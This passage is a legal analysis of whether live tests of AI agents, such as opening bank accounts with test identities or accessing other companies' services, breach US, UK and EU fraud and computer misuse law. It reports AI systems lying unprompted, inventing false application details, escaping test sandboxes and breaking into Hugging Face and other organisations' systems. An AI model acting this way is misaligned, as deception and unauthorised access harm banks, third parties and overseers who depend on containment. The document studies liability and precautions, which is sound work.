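The third version lacks the deception that bank fraud requires, because the bank knows the identity is a test, assuming that whoever signed the letter had authority to speak for the bank. Section 1014 could still apply on a very literal reading, because the agent enters false details to make the bank's software open an account. But it would be odd to say that the evaluator was trying to influence the bank with a statement the bank had approved.

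The bank cannot give permission on behalf of others, however. States issue driving licences, so a letter from a bank is unlikely to give anyone lawful authority to make a fake one. A false Social Security number raises a similar problem because, even if the evaluator has no intent to deceive the bank, the bank's systems may send the number to a credit bureau that knows nothing about the test. A test identity is legally safer if it uses no imitation government document and the bank stops the false number from reaching outside databases. Whether the agent had permission to use the bank's computers is a separate question under computer misuse law.

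### When the agent makes up the detail

An evaluator might tell an agent to use only an employee's true details and later find that it invented a job or a previous address to get past a question. This could realistically happen, since the model in the TaskRabbit test came up with its lie unprompted.

These offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and current law does not treat an agent as a person who can commit them, so a court would look at the people running the test. If they told the agent to lie, they are responsible for the lie. Under 18 U.S.C. 2(b), someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves can be punished as if they had done it. An evaluator who gave clear instructions and had no reason to expect a false answer lacks the knowledge that section 1014 requires.

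Most real cases would fall between these two. The District of Massachusetts instruction treats a statement as knowingly false if the defendant showed "reckless disregard for the truth with a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". Carelessness alone does not meet this standard, but an evaluator who suspects that the agent will invent details, and so chooses not to read what it submits, may well meet it.

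Earlier test results could also show that an evaluator knew an agent would lie. In *Shaw*, the Supreme Court cited a definition under which a person knowingly causes harm if they are aware that it is practically certain. Suppose an agent invented a detail in 10% of its runs on a mock bank. If it does so at the same rate on live applications, and the runs are independent, a lie is far from certain on any single application, but the chance of at least one in 50 is more than 99%. A prosecutor could argue that the evaluator knew the series would include false statements, while the evaluator could reply that they did not know of any particular one. No court seems to have decided this question for an AI agent, so running the 50 applications would be unwise.

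What the evaluator does after the run also matters. If they find a false answer in the logs but leave the account open and tell the agent to use it, they could turn an accident into a scheme. Stopping the test and correcting the record with the bank would be good evidence that they never intended to deceive anyone.

The simplest precaution is to hold each application until a person has checked it against a list of approved details. Like ARC Evals' approval of browser actions, this check makes an accidental false statement much less likely. But a reviewer who notices a false detail and approves it anyway can no longer blame the agent.

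### Moving test money

An evaluator who moves its own money between accounts it opened honestly has little reason to worry about money laundering, because the main US offence, 18 U.S.C. 1956, mostly concerns the proceeds of crime, and a research budget is not criminal proceeds. But if a fraudulent application produces a loan or a bonus, that money may be the proceeds of fraud, and sending it elsewhere to hide its source could be a second offence. Sending even lawfully obtained money into or out of the US can be an offence if the purpose is to promote certain crimes.

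An evaluator may need a licence if its agent handles money for other people. US rules on money transmission generally apply to businesses that accept money from one person and pass it to another person or place. An evaluator would not normally become such a business by having an agent move $5 between the evaluator's own accounts. If the agent collected payments from the public and forwarded them, the evaluator might have to register with FinCEN and obtain state licences.

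### The UK and the European Union

The UK has a single general fraud offence, which depends more on the person's honesty than the US statutes do. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. Nobody has to believe the lie, and the Act expressly covers representations submitted to a machine. False details in an agent's online application to a British bank could therefore be fraud even if no human read them.

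Gain and loss mean money or other property, as in the United States, but the Act defines property to include intangible property such as a debt. This makes it somewhat easier to argue that an account is a gain, at least once it holds money. But the prosecution must also prove dishonesty, which courts judge by the standards of ordinary decent people. An evaluator who kept careful records and planned to tell the bank afterwards could argue to a jury that the test was not dishonest. That argument has some force, but it is not one to rely on when planning a test.

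The Act is stricter than US law about details an agent might invent. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. An evaluator who has seen an agent invent details in 10% of mock runs knows that its next application might be untrue. The prosecution would still have to show that the evaluator was the one who made the representation, acted dishonestly, and intended to make a gain or cause a loss.

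The Identity Documents Act 2010 covers false documents. It is an offence to possess a document that one knows or believes to be false, intending to use it to establish personal information about oneself or to let someone else use it to establish or verify such information. The offence does not require an intention to obtain money. Simply possessing a false document without a reasonable excuse is a lesser offence. The Act also covers holding someone else's genuine document for an improper purpose, except when it is used to verify the identity of the person it belongs to. In the three-version example, an employee's real passport would therefore cause much less difficulty than a forged one. A letter from the bank might support a claim of reasonable excuse, but it would not clearly be a defence to the more serious charge.

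The EU's Directive 2019/713 is narrower and covers fraud involving non-cash means of payment. It requires member states to criminalise the fraudulent use of stolen or counterfeit payment instruments, such as cards. They must also criminalise transferring money by interfering with a computer system or its data without right, if this causes another person an unlawful loss and is done for unlawful gain. An agent that opened an empty account in an invented name would not obviously do either, and a transfer between the evaluator's own accounts would cause nobody a loss.

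The test could still be unlawful in the EU, because the directive sets only a minimum for national laws, and member states have their own fraud and forgery offences, which may go further. An evaluator would have to check the law of each country involved, including the country where the bank operates and the one that appears to have issued the identity document.

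## When is running an agent on another company's service computer misuse?

An evaluator who is honest with a bank can still break the law if the agent enters computers it has no right to use. In the United States, the risk is fairly low while the agent fills in a sign-up page that anyone may visit. It rises sharply once the bank has told the evaluator to stop or the agent gets into an account or internal system without permission. The first federal appeals court to consider AI agents sided with the agent's developer, but for reasons that would not help most evaluators. It is also unclear who is liable when an agent breaks in somewhere without being told to, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

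### What the US statute covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". Victims can also sue under the Act.

According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the term "protected computer" covers computers that only the federal government or a financial institution uses, computers used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and some voting systems. A computer does not need special security to qualify. Almost anything connected to the internet affects interstate commerce, and a bank's internal systems may qualify under both of the first two categories. Obtaining information is also easy to prove, since reading a page is usually enough. Most disputes are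 therefore about whether the defendant accessed the computer and whether they had authorisation.

A company that sues under the Act usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion counts as loss, so staff time can meet the threshold. If three bank analysts each spend 20 hours tracing a strange batch of applications, at $90 an hour, the bank has lost $5,400. One application would rarely cost that much to investigate, but a series of 50 might.

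Prosecutors do not need to prove loss for the basic offence, which carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years in some cases, including when the person acted for commercial advantage or to further another crime, which could be a false statement to a bank. A separate offence covers accessing a computer with intent to defraud and obtaining something of value. It raises the same questions about property as the wire fraud statute.

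### Permission and its withdrawal

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was authorised to use the database, but his department's policy forbade using it for private purposes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the test is whether a person can enter a system, or an area within it, whatever their reason. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, calls this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry and quotes the Court's worry that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

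This helps an evaluator whose use of a service is unusual only in its motive. A bank that invites the public to apply for accounts would struggle to argue that a visit became a crime because the visitor was doing research. But the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be a technical barrier, such as a password, or whether a rule in a contract or policy can also be one.

For public web pages, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has required more than a breach of a site's rules to make access unauthorised. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the court's 2022 decision in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, which held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. A bank's sign-up page is usually public too, but the account behind it is not, and the decision does not settle what happens if an agent gets a login by giving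 a false name. The evaluator could argue that the bank granted the access, and the bank could reply that it granted access to a person who does not exist.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) shows how an evaluator could lose permission. Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, and Power used that access to send promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, but Power continued from others. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing after the letter, because it then needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

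The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. If the bank throws him out and bans him, he cannot return just because he still has the key. They also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. They were reluctant to treat an IP address block alone as notice, since a blocked visitor may not realise the owner has withdrawn permission.

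It could be unclear whether an evaluator has had notice that a company forbids automated access, because an agent may receive a message that no human reads. If a bank's website displays a message that the bank does not accept automated applications, the agent may try again while the message sits unread in a log. It is undecided whether this counts as notice to the evaluator, but an evaluator who reads the log and lets the agent continue has clearly had notice.

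### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main case about agents concerns online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

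Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of areas that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself with a user-agent string, a short piece of text that names the visiting software. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant this way. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and California's equivalent law.

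On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Relying on *Power Ventures*, she found that customers' permission did not authorise Perplexity once Amazon had refused. She counted as loss the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the order as broad. It barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and it required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

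On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They said the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed whether that access was authorised. They therefore began by asking whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because everything passed through the user's browser. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to get in, and decided that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. They found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Assistant could not be responsible either, because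 the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was criminal, customers who asked the Assistant to shop for them might be guilty of aiding the crime. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this. California's law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it also depends on who accessed the computer or caused the access.

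The Ninth Circuit judges deliberately limited their decision. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not rule on tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence), and said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. They also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself have entered the website's servers.

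Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that an industry association supported the request, arguing that after the decision it was deeply uncertain when an operator is responsible for its agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on September 10, and the case went back to Chesney's court. The Ninth Circuit had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, so Amazon could still succeed with other evidence or claims.

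### How the ruling applies to an evaluator

The decision protected Perplexity because someone else was the user. In a typical live test, the evaluator chooses the task, runs the agent and wants the result, so a court asking who the user was would identify the evaluator.

The technical argument also fails because evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox on their own or rented servers, which would contact the bank directly in a live test. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid such connections. Moving the agent to a laptop in the evaluator's office would not help much, since the evaluator would still be the person using it.

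A test would most closely resemble Comet if a consenting employee ran the agent on a personal computer, logged in to their own account. A court might then find that the employee, rather than the organisation, accessed the bank. But the evaluator would have written the instructions and controlled the agent much more closely than Perplexity controlled the Assistant. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would only shift the legal risk from the organisation to the employee.

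Wu criticises the Ninth Circuit for making so much depend on where the software runs, since many agents now run on their developers' servers. He proposes asking whose purposes the agent is serving. If it is doing what its user wants, the user's permission should normally extend to the developer, but not if the developer is using the session for its own purposes. This is a better standard, because the same purchase should not become a crime when the software moves to another machine. It would still not help the evaluator much, because a test serves the evaluator's own purposes, and the employee who lends an account does not need the agent to do anything there.

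An evaluator would therefore have to argue that it had its own authorisation. That argument is respectable if it opened the account honestly and used the right password. Wu points out that a ban on certain software limits how a customer uses the service, much as the police department's policy limited why Van Buren could search the database. He also cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), in which a support company used automated tools to download files that its clients had a right to. Oracle's terms banned the tools, but the Ninth Circuit held that using them did not violate California's computer access law.

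These arguments are much weaker once a company has explicitly refused access. The Ninth Circuit did not overrule *Power Ventures*, and its concern for ordinary shoppers may not extend to an organisation that runs hundreds of automated applications after a bank has told it to stop. An evaluator who receives a letter refusing access should end the test.

These cases also would not help if the agent opened another customer's records or logged in with a password it had no right to use. *Van Buren* protects people who misuse access they have, but this agent would have entered a part of the system that was closed to it.

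### When nobody told the agent to do it

In the cases so far, the evaluator chose the website, but in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had not told its models to access the site. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, in a sandbox with one link to outside software. Anthropic then found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, after a mistake left the test environments connected to the internet.

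Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest that a company could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Roughly, someone is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. The lawyers argue that a company could be reckless if it gives a capable model the task of exploiting software flaws, deliberately switches off the model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet.

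One precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He said he wanted to show how poor the security was, and he designed the program to spread without attracting attention. It copied itself onto the same machines more often than he expected, and computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. Morris argued that he had never intended any damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because, under the law at the time, prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage.

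Under the Morris case, an evaluator cannot escape liability just because a program acted without further instructions or did more harm than expected. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI says it was trying to keep its models contained. The same difference weakens the lawyers' other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021). The court in that case allowed a claim over a remote software update that damaged a car's system, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

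The strongest objection to the recklessness theory is that the access has to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Failing to contain a dangerous agent may be very careless, but it is not the same as intending the agent to enter a particular company's computers. Cohen and colleagues say the precedents support liability whether one blames a rogue AI or human hubris, but that claim seems too strong.

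The provision also requires damage, which the CFAA defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. An agent that deletes files or crashes a service causes damage. If an agent only copies data, a court might find a loss but no damage.

As with an agent's false statements, a prosecutor could use earlier test results to show what the company knew. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that, according to the state of California, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company with that history can hardly claim to be surprised when another agent escapes. But knowing that an escape is a risk, even a large one, is not the same as being practically certain it will happen, which a court might treat as intention.

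Under the Ninth Circuit's view of agents as tools, a company cannot blame its agent for a break-in, and in an internal test there is no outside customer to blame either. But that view does not establish intent if no person intended the break-in. No court has yet ruled on how the CFAA's intent requirement applies to a break-in that an AI system chose.

A live test of a bank's sign-up differs from a sandbox leak because the evaluator sends the agent to the bank on purpose. If the bank has already refused permission, the evaluator intends the unauthorised access from the first request. A prosecutor would then need to prove only recklessness about any damage the agent caused. On this point, an evaluator who ignores a bank's refusal is in a worse legal position than a laboratory whose sandbox leaks, even if the leak does far more harm.

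The outcome changes if the bank has approved the test but the agent strays into a staff system. The recklessness provision mentions only access "without authorization", not access that exceeds an existing permission. The basic offence covers both, but the evaluator would have to intend to exceed the permission. Written authorisation therefore helps even when the agent breaks its limits, provided the evaluator did not expect it to and stops the run once they find out.

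Cohen and colleagues recommend recording the risk assessment, the containment measures and the name of whoever approves any reduction in safeguards. This is sensible, but the record can also be used against the company. If a memo identifies an open network route and the company goes ahead anyway, the memo would be good evidence that the company knew about the risk.

### Negligence and the official response

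A company that suffers a break-in might find it easier to sue for negligence, since it would not have to prove that anyone intended the access. It would have to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. The company would have to sue under state law, because the CFAA does not provide a negligence claim and rules out suits under the Act for negligent software design.

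A negligence claim under state law may also fail, because many American courts do not allow such claims for purely financial losses between parties who have no contract. The money a bank spends investigating an intrusion may count as such a loss. However, foreseeability will be easier to prove than it was. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that after the publicity around Hugging Face, the next organisation will find it harder to say that it could not have known.

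Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, had already told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing section 1028 on identity documents, section 1030 and the wire fraud statute. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies this priority to anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer, or uses AI during such access to further another crime.

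The order gives prosecutors more reason to pursue liability that already existed. It does not create an offence or lower the standard of proof, and it applies only if the access is already illegal. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they say that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order also combines the computer statute with two of the statutes that an evaluator might break by using a false identity in a test.

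State officials have responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly through laws other than those on computer misuse. On August 3, Alabama and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it could test responsibly. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena for the company's records as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

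California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a large number of people. It wants court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

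No court has ruled on California's allegations. If the state wins, the case could matter more to evaluators than a CFAA prosecution, because a nuisance claim does not require proof that anyone intended the agents to break in. The state can argue that the testing itself was unsafe. A nuisance has to affect the public, so careful tests on a few controlled accounts would be a much less obvious target.

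### British and European law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways stricter than the CFAA. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing any computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The offence does not require obtaining information or causing a loss. Because "any computer" includes the person's own, an evaluator who starts an agent on a rented server has already caused a computer to perform a function. Perplexity's argument about whose machine contacted Amazon would therefore be less useful in the UK.

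British courts are also more willing to consider why someone used a service. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. He argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The court held that this consent did not cover messages meant to disrupt the system. A bank similarly invites applications from the public, but it probably does not consent to large numbers of them from an agent whose operator does not want to become a customer. A single application with true details would be much easier to defend.

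Mishcon de Reya notes that section 1 requires intent and suggests that the law may have a gap where a company recklessly or negligently releases a dangerous system. Section 3 of the Act narrows the gap slightly, because it covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer. But they must also know that their act is unauthorised, so being reckless about whether an agent will escape is probably not enough. US law is similar on both points.

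The EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the person infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. An agent that fills in a public form with true details would not obviously infringe a security measure, but one that defeated a bank's bot detection might. The directive does not say whether such detection counts as a security measure. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, but national laws can be stricter.

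The directive also makes companies liable if poor supervision by a senior person allowed someone under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. This rule requires an offence by a person, so an employee would have to intend the illegal access. If an agent broke in without any employee intending it, the evaluator's failure to supervise the agent would not be enough.

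## Does a research purpose protect the evaluator?

Neither US nor UK law has a general research exemption from the fraud and computer misuse offences that a live test might involve. Some court decisions and official policies help researchers, but these mostly concern people who study public websites or look for security flaws. They offer much less protection to an evaluator whose agent goes through a bank's identity check.

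### False profiles on job sites

The case closest to a live test is *Sandvig v. Barr*, also called *Sandvig v. Sessions*, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided in 2020. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether the ranking software on hiring websites discriminated by race or gender. They planned to post fake jobs, create fake applicants and compare how the sites ranked them. Each posting or profile would state that it was fake, so that real employers and applicants would not waste time on it. The sites' terms of service prohibited false information, and the researchers argued that prosecuting them under the CFAA would violate their right to free speech.

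Judge John Bates held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, so the planned study would not be a crime either. He did not decide the free speech question. He reasoned that terms of service are long and change often, so they give people too little warning of what they could be imprisoned for. He also worried that treating a breach as a crime would turn "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Since the statute was ambiguous, he chose the narrower reading.

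None of this reasoning depends on the researchers' purpose. Someone who lied about their age on a job site out of vanity would have the same defence. The decision therefore gives evaluators no more protection than it gives anyone else, and that protection is weaker at a bank than at a job site.

Under the decision, a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password, that checks whether the visitor has a right to enter. Wilson and Mislove did not plan to get past one, since anyone could register on the sites they had chosen and they would log in with passwords they had created themselves. But Bates said a typical example of a gate was a requirement to enter a Social Security number or credit card, and a US bank normally asks for a Social Security number. If an agent enters an invented one, that looks much more like getting past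 a gate than like breaking a website's terms.

The court also did not decide whether using false or borrowed business details would make the access a crime, which is the question that matters most for identity checks. Wilson had once borrowed a real business's details to satisfy a check on the job site CareerBuilder. After Judge Bates asked about this, both researchers promised not to use real business information to authenticate themselves in the new study, so he did not have to rule on it.

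Bates dismissed the case as moot after deciding that the researchers' plans were legal under the CFAA, so they did not get an order protecting them. Other judges do not have to follow his reading of the statute, because the US District Court for the District of Columbia is a trial court. Bates noted that breaking a site's terms could still have civil consequences under other laws. He did not consider what would happen if a website sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, and he had no reason to discuss false statements to banks.

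### The Justice Department's charging policy

A US Department of Justice policy adopted in May 2022 does take a researcher's purpose into account. *9-48.000*, a section of the department's manual for federal prosecutors, directs them to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The policy seems to have remained in force in 2026, since the department still publishes it.

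The definition requires the person to access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and to do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that type of device or online service, or its users, safer.

A typical live test fits this definition badly because the evaluator is studying whether the agent can open an account, not how secure the bank is, though the result may also reveal something about the bank's defences. An evaluator could improve the fit by designing the study as a test of the identity check and sending the results to the bank. But if an AI company also uses the results to decide whether to release its model, a prosecutor could reasonably say that finding flaws was not the sole purpose.

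Other parts of the policy may help the evaluator more. The department says it will not treat a breach of terms as automatically ending a user's permission, and it gives fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example. It also rules out some cases based only on the terms of public websites that let people register "without human intervention". A bank that sends some applications to a reviewer may not fit that description.

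The protection ends if the company expressly withdraws permission, for instance in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the defendant has received and understood. This wording helps an evaluator whose agent received a refusal that no human read. But prosecutors can also prove that someone knew they lacked permission by pointing to technology meant to keep them out, even if it failed, and a bank's bot detection might count as such technology.

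The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not give defendants a right they can enforce in court. It applies only to the CFAA, and *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, notes that prosecutors have a number of statutes for computer-related crime. A prosecutor who declined to charge an evaluator with computer misuse could still bring a charge over a false name on a bank application. The policy does not bind state prosecutors. The bank could also still sue, because the policy has no effect on civil CFAA claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out.

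A later administration could also withdraw the policy and charge an evaluator for a test its predecessor would not have prosecuted, since federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a CFAA charge and ten years to bring one for a false statement to a bank. Even under the current text, prosecutors must consider whether a case involves "a new or expanding area of criminal activity" that needs deterring. After the Hugging Face attack and the executive order on AI-assisted crime, a prosecutor could easily argue that AI agents are such an area.

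The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that advises security researchers, welcomed the policy but wants Congress to change the statute. Its *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) describes the policy as only an agreement to exercise restraint and says it "falls far short" of protecting researchers. Congress has shown little interest in reform, and a 2013 reform bill called Aaron's Law did not pass.

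### The proposed British defence

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for research. In December 2025 the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one for researchers who meet certain safeguards. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that the government's plans for new laws in the May 2026 King's Speech included reform of the Act. Members of the House of Lords were still calling for reform that summer, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. The government does not appear to have published a bill containing the defence.

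The planned defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relied on people briefed on the proposals. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use the defence. About 300 people have this accreditation, in an industry of nearly 70,000.

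A defence like this would not cover a live test of a bank's sign-up, because filling in an application is not scanning. The accredited researcher would also have to carry out the test personally, not direct others to do it, but a live test is meant to show what an agent does on its own. The Record found that the government had not addressed whether an AI system's work could qualify. A defence to computer misuse would not excuse a false representation under the Fraud Act or a forged passport under the Identity Documents Act.

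Portugal has gone further with a 2025 decree that protects good-faith security work even when the researcher had no explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They must avoid harmful methods such as installing malware, and within ten days of the problem being fixed they must delete any data they obtained. An evaluator whose agent got through a weak identity check might be able to report that weakness as a vulnerability, but would still have to show that finding it was the only aim, the same difficulty as under the American policy.

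### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against someone who follows certain rules. An AI company might promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing its models in good faith. This would help outside researchers, because the experiments needed to find a model's dangerous behaviour may break the company's usage rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments and AI developers create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These safe harbours would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. The paper also aims to avoid a "liability gap", in which protecting the auditor leaves nobody responsible for harm.

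Both conditions are sensible, but the proposal doesn't cover live testing. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to use confidential information to examine AI companies, so the most important permission comes from the company being examined. In a live test, the company that built the model is often the party least likely to object.

An AI company that promises not to act against good-faith researchers gives up only its own claims. If a university team uses the company's model to apply for accounts at a bank, the bank could still claim the cost of investigating the applications, and an identity vendor could still bring a claim over a false document. A card network could also act if the team made payments that broke its rules, and a stranger could sue if the agent used their details. The promise would help an AI company testing its own model even less, because the only claims it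 covers are the company's own.

The company could offer to pay the team's legal costs and any damages. This would reassure a university's finance office, but it would not prevent a prosecution, and team members would still have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

A legislature could create a wider safe harbour that also blocked claims by banks and vendors, but a bank would then have to bear any losses from a study it had never agreed to. Removing only criminal liability would be fairer to the bank, but a small research group could still be sued.

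### Universities, companies and governments

A university has no special status under these laws. Wilson had funding and approval from an institutional review board, the committee that examines the ethics of research on people. Bates counted both as evidence that Wilson's plans were serious enough for a court to consider. He did not treat the board's approval as permission to use anyone's website, which a board cannot give. However, a university is less exposed than a company to the CFAA's higher penalty for acting for commercial advantage. A prosecutor might seek that penalty against a company testing a product it planned to sell.

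Government evaluators are only somewhat better protected. The CFAA and the identity document statute both exempt lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A standards body such as NIST is neither kind of agency, so its evaluators could not assume that these exemptions covered them. However, Congress's auditors have run undercover tests using invented applicants.

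US government employees have more protection from civil suits. Someone injured by a federal employee's negligence on the job must usually sue the United States, not the employee. The government has also kept its immunity from many claims based on deceit. This protection does not cover independent contractors, so a private laboratory would not gain it just by running the test under a government contract. It also does not protect anyone from criminal charges.

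In the UK, the AI Security Institute is part of the government but has no statute setting out its powers. A parliamentary committee recommended one in September 2026. The government did not commit to one in its response, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amending a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords to address statutory powers for the institute. The amendments would help with live tests only if the powers included access to other organisations' systems.

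The institute cannot safely assume that it is exempt from the Computer Misuse Act. People briefed on the planned reform told The Record that the government had acknowledged that the Act was constraining the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. Police forces and intelligence agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with computers under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, but the institute cannot apply for one.

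A government evaluator's main advantage may be practical. A bank is more likely to respond to its requests, and the evaluator can ask the bank's regulator to help arrange a test.

### Should the law protect live tests?

People who want a wider defence argue that informal assurances are not enough. A British researcher whose company works with the police told a senior officer that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups told The Record that nobody can run a business, buy professional insurance or instruct colleagues on that basis. An evaluator who relies on the American charging policy has the same problem. Criminals can test their agents on real banks without worrying about terms of service, so the law may leave them knowing more about the danger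 than evaluators do.

Industry groups add that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from people who want the reform and concerns security research, where honest researchers, unlike thieves, usually report flaws instead of exploiting them.

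Research is much harder to distinguish from fraud when it involves opening accounts. A fraudster may open an account in a false name and leave it empty for months before using it. Until money moves, this looks the same to the bank as a careful live test. If research were a defence, a fraudster caught at that stage could produce a research plan and a few pages of notes, and prosecutors would have to prove that the project was a sham. The Record reported that the British government is similarly worried about giving malicious actors legal cover. Offences such as making a false statement to a bank are useful partly because prosecutors do not have to wait for a loss.

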